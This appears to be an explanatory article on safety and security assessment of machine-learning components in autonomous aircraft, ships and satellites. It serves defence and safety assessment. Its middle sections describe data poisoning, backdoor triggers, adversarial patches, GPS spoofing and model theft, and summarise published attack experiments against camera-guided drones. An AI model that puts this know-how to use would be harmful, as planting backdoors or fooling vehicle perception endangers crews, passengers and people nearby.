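# Safety and security analysis of AI components in autonomous aircraft, ships and satellites

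## The AI component, the vehicle around it and what counts as safe

An autonomous vehicle carries out part or all of its task without a person steering it. Examples include delivery drones, cargo ships that a crew on shore watches over, and satellites that correct their own orbits. Some of them use machine learning for a step of the task, such as recognising a runway, spotting another vessel in a camera image or choosing when to fire a thruster. In machine learning, an algorithm fits a mathematical function to examples, so nobody has to write the rule by hand. The vehicle then applies that function to scenes that were not among the examples.

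Engineers assessed the safety of aircraft, ships and spacecraft long before these vehicles used trained functions. They list the ways a part can fail, trace how each failure affects the vehicle, and set a limit on how often it may happen. A trained function is hard to assess this way because its developers usually cannot determine what rule it follows, and they expect it to be wrong some of the time. An attacker can also sometimes cause an error at a chosen moment.

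### From the camera to the brakes

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), from NASA's Ames Research Center, uses an emergency braking system for a taxiing aircraft as a worked example. The system looks for No Entry signs, which mark areas of an airport that the aircraft must not enter.

A camera on the aircraft produces video. Pre-processing turns the video into a sequence of still images of the kind the developers used in training. The model, a deep neural network, classifies each image as showing a sign or not. Post-processing confirms a sign if enough of twelve successive classifications are detections, in any order. The confirmation goes to a controller, the only part of the chain that can change how the aircraft moves. The controller sends either an alert to the crew or a command to the brakes.

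The aircraft's speed and braking and the pilot's reaction time limit how long the system can take. Pai's example assumes a taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), a pilot who needs 3 seconds to react, brakes that slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second, and a sign that the system must detect from 85 metres away. The aircraft travels about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to collect twelve answers and raise the alert, and the system fails if it takes longer, even if the answers are correct.

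The model is the trained function alone. The AI component is the model together with the hardware and software it needs to run in the vehicle, including pre-processing and post-processing. The vehicle is the AI component and everything else, including the airframe or hull, the controller, the brakes or rudder, and the people and equipment that control it from the ground or shore.

An AI component can produce the correct output even when its model makes errors. If confirming a sign took four detections in twelve images, the model could miss the sign in eight of them and the alert would still sound. The component can also fail when the model is not at fault, for instance because pre-processing delivers images with different colours from those in training, or because the processor is too slow. Where engineers draw the component's boundary also determines which part a fault is attributed to.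 The braking design that Pai adapted treated post-processing as part of the controller, so a sign missed by the network counted as the controller's failure to track it. Pai moved post-processing into the AI component because it only makes sense together with the detector that feeds it.

The chain looks similar in underwater vehicles and spacecraft. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable on the seabed. A neural network labels the parts of a sonar image, a planner uses the labels to choose a path, and the thrusters move the vehicle along it. They also describe a spacecraft for removing debris from orbit, which uses camera data to choose a gripping point and then moves a robotic arm. Tests of the spacecraft system showed why the analysis should include the hardware, because some requirements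 that the gripping system seemed to meet in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical equipment.

### How a fixed model can have a probability of failure

Most models in vehicles do not keep learning in service. Once the developers freeze such a model, it is a fixed function that gives the same answer for the same image every time and in every aircraft of the fleet. It does not wear out as a bearing does, and it involves no randomness. Its errors are therefore systematic, so if it misreads an image once, it will misread that image every time.

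The chance comes from outside, from the images that the world happens to supply. Pai defines the probability of failure as a sum over all possible inputs *x*:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

The term **1**<sub>f</sub>(*x*) equals 1 if the model *f* is wrong on input *x* and 0 if it is correct. Pr(*x*) is the frequency of that input in service. The sum is the share of answers that would be wrong if the model operated forever.

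A model's failure probability is meaningful only if we specify where and when the vehicle will operate. Suppose a model misreads every sign with a low sun directly behind it and reads all the others correctly. If one sign in 2,000 appears in that light, the model's failure probability is 1 in 2,000. At an airport whose busiest taxiway faces the sunset, the same model's failure probability might be 1 in 50.

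That statement of conditions is called the operating domain. In it, developers specify the weather, lighting, places and traffic in which the AI component works. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for two such descriptions, one for the whole system and one for the part that contains the machine learning. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, adds that the narrower description also governs the data that developers collect, and that EASA gives them no format or method for writing either one. The two can differ. For example, an aircraft may have permission to taxi at night when its sign detector's domain includes only daylight, so something else has to do the detector's job at night. Pai's formula also requires the frequency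 of each condition.

Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because that would require a list of every image the camera could produce, with the right answer for each. Learning theory provides upper bounds that hold with a stated confidence, and tests on fresh data provide estimates.

Aviation has so far avoided assigning such numbers to software, although the same formula would fit, because programming bugs are also systematic and triggered by inputs. The prevailing guidelines rely instead on a disciplined process for finding and removing errors. This makes sense when a correct program is achievable. But a trained model still gives some wrong answers after its developers have done everything properly, and the safety assessment has to establish how many. Pai expects regulators to require both a disciplined process and such a number for AI components.

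### Severity, safety targets and assurance levels

A hazard is a state of the vehicle that can lead to death, injury, damage or loss of the vehicle. The usual term in aviation documents is "failure condition". In the braking example, one hazard is that the alert stays silent while the crew is unaware of the restricted area, and another is that the alert malfunctions. Assessors grade each hazard by the severity of its effects, and the grade sets the safety target, which is the highest acceptable probability of that hazard.

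The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the scale for large aeroplanes in the United States in its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) divides small aeroplanes into four classes, each with its own limits. Class I, typically aeroplanes with a single piston engine and weighing up to 6,000 pounds (2.7 tonnes), has the loosest limits.

| Severity | Typical effects | Limit per flight hour, large aeroplanes | Limit per flight hour, Class I |
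|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Hazardous | Crew cannot be relied on to do its tasks, or a few people suffer serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |

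These are orders of magnitude, averaged over the whole operating life of all aeroplanes of a type. A fleet of 500 aeroplanes that fly 60,000 hours each accumulates 30 million hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, one catastrophic hazard would be expected to occur 0.03 times across the fleet. According to the training company Sofema Aviation (2024), EASA uses the same limit for conditions that it calls extremely improbable.

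The limits come from accident records and round-number assumptions. The small-aeroplane circular, which interprets the rules as they stood in 2011, starts from about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in poor visibility, attributes a tenth of them to the aeroplane's own systems, and assumes ten different failure conditions that could each kill. The result is 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for each condition. For large aircraft, the International Federation of Airworthiness starts from 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together and assumes a hundred such conditions, which gives 10⁻⁹ for each. The same organisation reports that EASA plans to hold electric air taxis to 10⁻⁹ when they carry passengers over congested areas, so the limit does not depend on size alone. Under the small-aeroplane circular, a design with many more than ten ways to fail catastrophically may also need a stricter limit.

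On a large aeroplane, no single failure may cause a catastrophic hazard, however improbable that failure is. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Two copies of the same frozen model will make the same error on the same input, so their failures count as one.

Severity also determines the assurance level, which is how rigorously the regulator requires an item to be developed. This rigour is meant to catch mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. The levels for software and complex electronics start at A, the strictest. For a primary system whose failure would be catastrophic, the FAA requires level C in Class I, B in Class III and A in Class IV, the small commuter airliners. A developer must meet both the safety target and the assurance level, because they address different problems. According to Werner, EASA's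 counterpart for trained models is "learning assurance".

Severity depends heavily on what surrounds the component. Both hazards in the braking example rank as minor, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour, because the pilots are already looking for the signs and the system only backs them up. Without pilots, missing the same sign could put the aircraft on a road that crosses the taxiway, with nobody to notice. The severity scale also depends on the crew, since much of what separates minor from major and major from hazardous is how hard the crew has to work. Applying the scale to an aircraft with no one on board therefore requires measuring something else.

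A wrong output also needs a definition. The guidance that follows EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* in the specifications for large aeroplanes gives a good model in its treatment of the artificial horizon, the instrument that shows pilots how the aircraft is tilted. In general, an error above 5 degrees in pitch or 10 degrees in roll is dangerous, and the probability of such an error without a warning should be "extremely remote", which the FAA's scale pairs with hazardous conditions. A requirement on an AI component can likewise specify an error size, a probability and whether the error triggers a warning. "From a safety target to a required error rate" explains how to derive the probability.

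Ships and satellites are judged by different standards. Assessors usually ask whether an autonomous ship is at least as safe as a conventional ship doing the same work, so they compare it with a human bridge crew, including the crew's known habits and failings. Most satellites carry no people, so their assessors consider loss of the mission, collisions with other spacecraft, and the hazard from debris that collisions leave in orbit.

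### Accidents and attacks

All these probabilities concern unintended events. The FAA tells applicants to consider events from outside the aeroplane, such as gusts, icing and bird strikes, but excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts" from its definition of such events. Deliberate acts are a security matter, and the circular lists separate industry documents for security. Safety engineers estimate how often a part fails, while security engineers examine what an adversary could do and what would stop it.

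That division of labour works tolerably well for a bearing but not for a trained model, as the formula above shows. The probability of failure is low when the inputs that the model gets wrong are rare in nature. But an attacker who knows one of those inputs and can put it in front of the camera will make the model fail, even if it gets only one natural image in a million wrong. The risk then depends on the chance that somebody tries this and succeeds, which accident statistics of the kind behind the FAA's scale do not provide.

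Security-informed safety is an attempt to reunite safety and security analysis by counting deliberate attacks among the causes of hazards. In *Security-Informed Safety Analysis of Autonomous Transport Systems Considering AI-Powered Cyberattacks and Protection*, Illiashenko and colleagues (2023) develop this approach for drones, ships and satellites, using a table-based method called SISMECA. They object that designers traditionally put safety and reliability first and add cybersecurity afterwards. They also assert that in modern autonomous vehicles an attacker is more likely to exploit a weakness than hardware is to fail. They give no figures for that comparison, and the relative likelihood must vary a good deal between a delivery drone and a satellite. A joint assessment is justified even without this claim, because an attack can produce the same hazard as a fault, with the same danger to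 people on board or below.

### AI that guards the vehicle and AI that operates it

The worked cases in Illiashenko and colleagues use AI as a safeguard. In the shipping case, a neural network examines data for signs of an intrusion into the shore control centre, from which people monitor and steer the ship. The network can raise an alarm but does no steering itself. If it misses an attack, the ship is exposed to whatever the attacker does next. The sign detector in the taxiing aircraft, by contrast, performs a vehicle function, and its output passes down the chain to the brakes.

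One product can use AI both to protect a vehicle and to control it. The drone in the aviation case carries a learned intrusion detector, and when the detector finds an attack, a second learned system chooses the route home. Illiashenko and colleagues treat that second system as part of the defence, but a safety assessment has to treat it as a vehicle function too, because it determines where the drone flies. They accept that failures of protective AI can themselves put a vehicle in a dangerous state, so even a system used only for defence needs some of the same scrutiny.

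The paper says little about AI that performs a vehicle function. It describes such AI as itself an "object of protection", whose vulnerabilities analysts must consider as they would those of any other subsystem. This principle is hard to dispute, but the paper does not apply it. Its cases concern AI used as a defence, and it treats that AI as a black box. Analysts of a model that reads signs or steers a ship have to look inside the component, because an attacker can tamper with the training data, the camera image or the processor, and each attack leaves different traces and needs a different defence.

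## How an AI component can be attacked or fail

An AI component in a vehicle has two sets of weaknesses. Two fields of research describe them, and each leaves out much of what the other covers. The first, adversarial machine learning, studies attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the latest version of a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies these attacks but leaves attacks on the computers that run the model to conventional cybersecurity. In the second field, drone security, *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) catalogues attacks on a drone's radio links, firmware and satellite navigation.

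The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by whether the attack happens during training or in service. An attacker may want to stop the model from giving timely answers (availability), make it give wrong ones (integrity), or extract information about the model or its training data (privacy). A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send it inputs and read the answers. Most real attackers would fall between the two.

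### Training data, pre-trained parts and the stored model

Poisoning is tampering with training data or pre-trained parts so that the finished model misbehaves. An attacker can poison the data by inserting or changing some of the training examples, which is easiest when developers collect images from public sources. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets used in training.

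The crudest way to poison training data is to change its labels, for instance by marking pictures of No Entry signs as pictures without a sign. If the attacker changes many labels at random, the model becomes less accurate overall, and ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal the damage. A targeted attack changes the model's answer on only a few chosen inputs. It can work even when the attacker can alter only the images, not the labels.

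A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker adds a small mark to some training images and gives those images a false label, so the model learns to associate the mark with the label. The model still answers normally when the mark is absent, so accuracy tests on clean images don't reveal the backdoor. The attacker must later put the trigger in front of the camera, unless it appears there by chance. Researchers have also used sunglasses, earrings and natural reflections as triggers, and a wet taxiway could set off a backdoor that responds to reflections.

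To find a backdoor, developers can look for unusual training examples, try to reconstruct the trigger, or inspect the finished model. Most of these methods assume that the trigger is a fixed pattern. According to work that Vassilev and colleagues cite, it is theoretically impossible to distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without further assumptions about the attack. Because tests of the finished model cannot rule out a backdoor, records of where the data came from are important evidence.

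Developers often start from a network that someone else has trained on general images and then retrain its last layers on their own data. An attacker at the supplier can therefore plant a backdoor without access to the vehicle's developer. Some backdoors survive the retraining, and others are part of the network's structure. Poisoned data and poisoned components both affect every vehicle that carries the same frozen copy of the model until developers retrain or replace it.

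The finished model is stored in the vehicle's memory as a set of numbers, called weights. Someone who can write to that memory can change them. The change lasts until the computer loads a clean copy, and its effect can range from an undetectable difference in the output to no output at all. The section "Satellites: image screening, pointing and control in orbit" covers altered bits in stored weights. The hardware can also fail without an attacker. Veprytska and Kharchenko (2024), in *Analysis of AI powered attacks and protection of UAV assets*, list extreme temperatures, humidity and radiation among the causes. They add that equipment built for such conditions usually has less computing power, which restricts the choice of model.

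### Adversarial inputs and the physical scene

An adversarial input is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often slightly, so that the model gives a wrong output. Suppose the model *f* is correct on an image *x*. A change *δ* makes the image adversarial if

$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x+\delta) \ne f(x)$$

The first condition limits the size of the change to *ε*. Researchers use measures such as the number of pixels changed, the largest change to any pixel, or the total change across the image. The second condition requires the output to change. In a targeted attack, the output must also equal a value the attacker chose. If the output is a number, such as a distance, its error must exceed some tolerance.

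Small changes to an image can be enough to cause an error because their effects can add up across many pixels. A greyscale image of 160 by 96 pixels has 15,360 of them, and an attacker can change each one very slightly in the direction that pushes the output towards the same error. A white-box attacker can calculate those directions from the model.

This definition assumes that the attacker can edit the image directly. Someone outside the vehicle usually has to change the scene and let the camera take the picture. The usual tool is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that can be as conspicuous as a poster. The limit then applies to the area that the pattern covers, and the pattern has to work in many different pictures. If *P* is the patch and *T* is everything that happens between the scene and the finished image, the attacker wants

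$$\Pr_{T}\big[\,f(T(x,P)) \text{ is wrong}\,\big]$$

to be close to 1 over all the conditions in which the vehicle might see the patch. When the distance doubles, the patch covers a quarter as many pixels. A slanted view distorts the pattern, shade reduces its contrast, and neither the printer nor the camera reproduces it exactly. Attackers can allow for this by optimising the pattern over many simulated views. Vassilev and colleagues cite black and white stickers that made a model misread road signs under a range of physical conditions.

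Post-processing makes some attacks harder. If four detections in twelve images confirm a No Entry sign, a patch that hides the sign from the taxiing aircraft has to work in at least nine of the images, while a patch that imitates a sign has to work in only four. A lower threshold protects the aircraft against missed signs but makes false alarms easier to cause.

An attacker who uses an adversarial patch needs physical access to a place the camera will see. The patch can make the system miss an object, detect one that isn't there or measure something incorrectly. The effect lasts as long as the patch stays in view.

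### Flying adversarial patches

In 2023, researchers in Germany tested whether one drone could lead another off course by carrying a patch. The target was a Crazyflie, a very small research drone that follows a person. Its neural network, PULP-Frontnet, estimates from a 160-by-96-pixel image where the person is and which way they are facing. The controller moves the drone to keep the person in the centre of the picture, so a false estimate changes where the drone flies.

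In *Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) first tested their attack purely digitally, by inserting a pattern into 4,028 images. They optimised both the pattern and its placement to make the network report a position chosen by the attacker, regardless of where the person in the image was. The attack worked best with up to four chosen positions. Positions that were rare in the network's training data were harder to produce.

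Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023), in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, carried out the attack in flight. They added 2,116 images from their laboratory to the dataset, for a total of 6,144, and kept a tenth of them for testing. They also distorted the patches at random to imitate the effects of airflow. The drone runs a quantised version of the network, in which the stored numbers are rounded to save memory and computation, so they tested the patches on that version too. When they optimised the pattern and its position together, the average test loss, which measures how far the network's answer is from the attacker's target, was 0.046 for patches designed on the quantised network and 0.052 for patches designed on the unrounded one. With random, fixed positions, the loss was 0.162 even for patches designed on the quantised network,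 so placement mattered more than exact knowledge of the stored numbers.

In the flights, the attacking drone carried a printed patch on each side. It tried to pull the victim along a smooth curve that extended half a metre to either side of the centre. The researchers measured how far the victim was from that curve in three situations.

| Present in the flight space | Mean distance from the attacker's curve | Standard deviation |
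|---|---|---|
| Person and victim drone | 0.57 m | 0.25 m |
| Attacking drone and victim drone | 0.47 m | 0.24 m |
| Person, attacking drone and victim drone | 0.34 m | 0.22 m |

The baseline distance is 0.57 metres, measured with only the person present and no attack. The attacking drone on its own reduced the distance by 0.10 metres, or about 18 percent, which is less than half a standard deviation. With everyone present, the distance was 0.34 metres. In the second half of that flight, however, the person drew the victim away from the attacker, and Hanfeld and colleagues attribute part of the low figure to the person's path. Drag from the patch also kept the attacking drone from flying fast.

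The flight data support the claim that a patch on another aircraft can distract a camera-guided drone from the person it is following. This is weaker than the paper's conclusion that the attack successfully "kidnapped" the drone. None of the three flights used a blank sheet the same size as the patch, so the data cannot separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of a large object in front of the camera.

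The attack was white-box, because PULP-Frontnet is public. Later evidence suggests that keeping a model secret would give only limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can deceive classifiers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries, and that an attack designed on a substitute model often works on the original. They report mixed evidence on models that combine several kinds of data, since some resist attacks better but others fail when the attacker manipulates every kind at once. Shrestha and colleagues write that adversarial inputs could also make a drone swerve to avoid an obstacle that does not exist.

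### False signals, messages and updates

Spoofing means sending a false signal that a sensor or receiver accepts as real. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and Shrestha and colleagues explain that an imitation only has to be slightly stronger than the real signal. The attacker needs a transmitter within range but doesn't need access to the vehicle's software. The false position lasts until the transmission ends and the navigation system recovers.

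The model may work correctly throughout a spoofing attack. A route planner that receives a false position can calculate a good route from the wrong place, and retraining the planner would not help. Jamming drowns out the real signal with noise, leaving the component with old data or none. The cause of an accident can be hard to establish afterwards. In 2012 an S-100 drone crashed into its control vehicle in South Korea, killing one person and injuring two. The country's military reportedly investigated whether North Korean interference with GPS caused the crash. "Ships: detecting other vessels, false position data and the new international code" covers GNSS interference at sea.

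Network messages give a vehicle information that its own sensors may lack, such as the positions of distant traffic. An attacker needs access to the communication link to tamper with them. Veprytska and Kharchenko write that links between drones and ground stations are sometimes unprotected, or protected by a single authentication factor that is easy to compromise. Once on the link, an attacker can change messages, invent them, or record genuine ones and resend them later. Encryption alone does not prevent resending, because the attacker does not have to read a message to repeat it. Invented messages can make nonexistent drones appear to the vehicle, and repeated ones can make real drones appear at their earlier positions. The effect usually ends soon after the false messages stop.

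A malicious firmware update can do more lasting damage, because it stays in place until someone installs a clean version, and it may affect a whole fleet. The attacker modifies a genuine firmware file and tries to get the vehicle to install it. This requires either defeating the vehicle's check on the file's origin or tampering with the file at the supplier. According to Shrestha and colleagues, the modified firmware can give the attacker complete control of a drone, including whatever the AI component sends to the controller.

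Even a genuine update can contain an attack if developers retrain the model on data collected in service. Vassilev and colleagues describe this problem in systems that detect attacks on industrial plants. The attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while the operator is collecting new training data. The retrained detector then treats a later, real attack as normal.

### Copying the model

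In model theft, an attacker copies a model or enough of it to be useful. The attacker can steal the file, or send the model many inputs, record its outputs and train a substitute on them. Someone who buys the same type of drone may be able to train a substitute at home if they can read the model's outputs. The theft doesn't change the victim's vehicle or its output. The attacker can use the copy to develop adversarial inputs in private, and it remains useful for as long as the fleet keeps the same model.

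In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured how much inside knowledge of a model helps an attacker. They trained a simple network to sort small pictures into ten categories, which it did with 73 percent accuracy. An attacker with the complete model reduced this to 8 percent. An attacker who knew neither the training data nor the network's structure, and had to train a substitute from scratch, still reduced it to 18 percent. When the substitute's training images were blurred to imitate a different camera, the attack reduced accuracy to 20 percent. Keeping the model secret helped, but an attacker without inside knowledge could still cause most of the loss in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary from model to model, and this one was much simpler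 than a vehicle's detector.

### What appears at the output

The rest of the vehicle receives only the AI component's output. Most attacks appear in that output as one of a few kinds of failure, which ordinary conditions can also cause.

| Output failure | Example | Possible attack | Possible cause without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The component does not report a boat ahead | Adversarial patch or backdoor trigger | Fog, glare or an unfamiliar type of boat |
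| False object | A drone swerves in an empty sky | Adversarial patch or invented messages | Reflections or dirt on the lens |
| Wrong value | The runway appears several metres left of its true position | Spoofed position signal or adversarial patch | Vibration has shifted the camera |
| Late | The alert sounds after the aircraft has passed the sign | Inputs that need unusually long computation, or a flood of messages | An overheated processor slows down |
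| Frozen | The reported position stays the same while the ship moves | Jamming or repeated messages | Ice on the lens, a worn connector or a software crash |
| Confidently wrong | The component reports clear water with 99 percent confidence when there is a boat ahead | Adversarial input optimised for high confidence | A scene outside the operating domain |

In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky and crashed into it, killing the driver. CNA (2020), a US research organisation, attributes the failure to training data that lacked such a scene. While preparing an attack, RAND's researchers found that one of their detection models often labelled a Jeep in the desert as a building, even before anyone had attached a patch to the Jeep.

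A wrong answer is particularly dangerous when it has a high confidence score, because the rest of the system may then accept it. The model calculates that score from the same image as the answer, so whatever caused it to misidentify the object can also make the score unreliable.

An attack and a natural fault can produce the same output, so analysts can use one list of output failures for both when they trace effects through the vehicle. They still have to find the cause to fix the problem, since retraining a model, for example, will not stop GPS spoofing.

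### How practical are physical attacks?

In 2019 Harvard's Belfer Center warned that a few pieces of tape could make a self-driving car misidentify a stop sign as a green light, and that critical parts of society were already vulnerable. But in 2022 a RAND study found that attacks meant to hide objects posed less risk to US military systems than academic research implied.

Zhang and colleagues put printed patches on a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They gave the attacker full knowledge of the three detection models. When they added the patches digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patches worked only at low altitude, where they could make a model detect the Jeep as two separate objects. Above about 100 feet (30 metres), the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. To hide something from an aircraft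 at a realistic distance, an attacker might need a patch the size of a football field.

The researchers found radar attacks impractical. In a simulation, small metal reflectors on top of vehicles reduced the detector's score from 57 to 32 percent on a measure of how well it finds and correctly identifies vehicles. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56 percent. The reflectors also made the vehicles easier for people to spot in the radar image.

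They also argue that even if a patch worked in 99 percent of video frames, the detector would still recognise the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. That is often enough to track a Jeep from the air, but too slow for the taxiing aircraft, which has 1.2 seconds to collect its images. The calculation also depends on the successful detections being spread evenly. Failures may instead come in long runs, because successive frames look alike and a frozen model repeats its errors.

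Distance also protects many autonomous vehicles less than it did in RAND's scenario, because a landing drone or docking ship has to approach the things it looks at, while a surveillance aircraft can stay far from its target. A patch that is useless at 200 metres may start to work at 20, when little time remains to correct the error. RAND also left out decoys, and a false obstacle can be dangerous if it makes a vehicle brake or swerve. RAND's argument applies best to a satellite photographing the ground from orbit, although "Satellites: image screening, pointing and control in orbit" describes an attack on a cloud detector. "Ships: detecting other vessels, false position data and the new international code" covers tests on ship perception.

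Later work mostly concerns where defenders should focus. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees that attacks developed in academic research may fail in real situations, and argues that ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, probably most, adversarial attacks, but still recommends that testers attack the AI component.

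Evidence from crime also suggests that attackers prefer simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing websites had marked as uncertain. The researchers identified 100 adversarial inputs, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no mathematical optimisation. But the comparison with ordinary cyberattacks assumes that the attacker can get into the system. If a vehicle's computer is well isolated, putting a poster in front of its camera may be easier.

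*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that good system and process design can control the risk without a model that resists every attack, though it accepts that some uses justify a more robust model. The record of defences built into models supports this view. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study in which researchers defeated 13 published defences and another in which researchers bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial inputs. Training a model on adversarial inputs helps, but usually makes it less accurate on normal ones. Formal verification can prove that a network resists small changes to its input, but requires too much computation for large networks.

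Physical attacks deserve the most attention when strangers can get close to the scene and the vehicle has only seconds to react. This applies much more to a delivery drone landing in a garden than to a satellite photographing a desert.

### The draft European standard

A proposed European standard, prEN 18282, would require developers to address many of these attacks. The draft, *Artificial intelligence*, comes from CEN/CLC/JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It supports the cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, but developers can also apply it to other systems. The draft went to CEN's members for comment on 7 May 2026, and a standards catalogue lists its publication date as 12 January 2027.

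The draft covers data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality such as model theft, and flaws in the model itself. For each, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve an attack, and to limit its consequences. It also sets requirements for adversarial testing, including what the tests assume about the attacker's knowledge. The test record should state that assumption because the score depends on it, as it did for RAND's classifier.

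CEN/CLC/JTC 21 accepts in its draft that nobody can eliminate every risk. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a developer may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so the developer has to secure the vehicle's radio links, firmware and satellite navigation separately.

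## Tracing an attack upward to its effect on the vehicle

A safety assessor needs to know which attacks can lead to a hazard. One way to find out is to trace each attack upward from the weakness it exploits, through the part it disturbs, to the vehicle's movement. Analysts usually record this in a table with one row per attack. The format comes from an older table engineers use for ordinary breakdowns.

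### From failure tables to attack tables

Engineers call the older table FMECA, for Failure Modes, Effects and Criticality Analysis. They divide the vehicle into components and list the ways in which each can fail. A rudder motor, for instance, might seize or turn too slowly. They write down what each failure would do to the vehicle, then rate its severity, its probability and how easily the crew or the equipment would detect it. In a common version, each of these gets a score from 1 to 10, and the product is the risk priority number:

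$$\text{RPN} = S \times P \times D$$

A failure that is hard to detect gets a high detection score *D*. Engineers deal with the failures that have the highest RPN first.

IMECA (Intrusion Modes, Effects and Criticality Analysis) uses the same layout for attacks. Each row names a threat, a vulnerability, an attack that exploits it and the effect on the system. A row for a delivery drone might name a thief as the threat, an unprotected radio link as the vulnerability, a false landing command as the attack and a landing in the wrong street as the effect. Analysts rate the probability (PRE) and the severity (SVE) and combine them into a criticality (CRT):

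$$\text{CRT} = \text{PRE} \times \text{SVE}$$

An extended version includes the difficulty of recovery (REC), which is low if the operator can restore the system quickly and cheaply:

$$\text{CRT} = \text{PRE} \times \text{SVE} \times \text{REC}$$

The ratings are usually low, medium or high, so the multiplication sign stands for looking up a cell in a risk matrix, a grid with probability along one side and severity along the other. Green cells mark low risks, yellow cells mark moderate risks, and red cells mark risks that must be reduced.

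IMECA has one column for effects, so a leaked passenger list and a ship turning towards rocks appear in the same place. In *Security-Informed Safety Analysis of Autonomous Transport Systems Considering AI-Powered Cyberattacks and Protection*, Illiashenko and colleagues introduce SISMECA, which splits that column into effects on security and effects on safety, and keeps only the attacks that affect safety. They argue that few projects have the resources for both a complete FMECA and a complete IMECA. The SISMECA table also lists countermeasures and whether the developer, regulator, operator or user has to carry them out.

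### A ship, a drone and a satellite network

The paper applies the method to three cases. In the ship case, the weak point is the screens and controls in the shore control centre. An attacker could impersonate an authorised user, tamper with data, read confidential information, block access or gain administrator rights. These five attacks all get the same ratings, while a sixth, falsifying the logs, gets lower ones.

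In the drone case, an attacker jams a company's surveillance drone so that it loses contact with its ground station and switches to autopilot, then sends false GPS signals to make it land where the attacker wants. In the third case, attackers target a satellite network's communication links, power supply and firmware.

| Vehicle | Attack | Probability | Severity | Difficulty of recovery | Criticality without / with recovery |
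|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | Five attacks on the shore controls | Medium | High | Medium | High / medium |
| Ship | Falsified logs | Low | Medium | Medium | Low / low |
| Drone | GPS spoofing | Medium | High | High | High / high |
| Drone | GPS jamming | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium / medium |
| Satellites | Flood of messages | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium / low |
| Satellites | Draining the power supply | Low | Medium | High | Low / medium |
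| Satellites | Tampering with firmware | Low | High | Medium | Medium / medium |
| Satellites | Intercepting the link to the ground | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium / low |
| Satellites | Manipulating data on that link | Medium | High | Medium | High / high |

Illiashenko and colleagues then estimate what AI-based countermeasures would achieve if only one of the four parties acted. Measures by the developer, the regulator or the user lower the criticality of the five main attacks on the ship from high to medium, because they make the attacks less likely to succeed. They also lower the criticality of GPS spoofing and satellite data manipulation from high to medium. Measures by the operator do not reduce the risk in any of the three cases. The paper does not explain why, and the result is surprising for a shore control centre, where the operator normally decides who gets an account and when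 to install updates.

The SISMECA tables cover one attack from each case and include only measures by the developer. The ratings below list probability first and severity second.

| Attack and effect on safety | At the start | Security measures only | Safety measures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation at the shore centre leads to malicious commands | Medium × high | Low × high | Medium × medium | Low × medium |
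| Jamming leads to damage by an uncontrolled drone | Medium × medium | Medium × medium | Medium × low | Low × low |
| Power depletion leads to an "uncontrolled drop" of a satellite | Low × medium | Low × medium | Low × low | Low × low |

The result is clearest for the ship, whose risk is high without any countermeasures. Security measures make a successful attack less likely, and safety measures make its effects less severe. Either kind alone reduces the risk to medium, and both together reduce it to low. If a shipping company spent its whole budget on network security, its ship would still carry out malicious commands from any attacker who got through.

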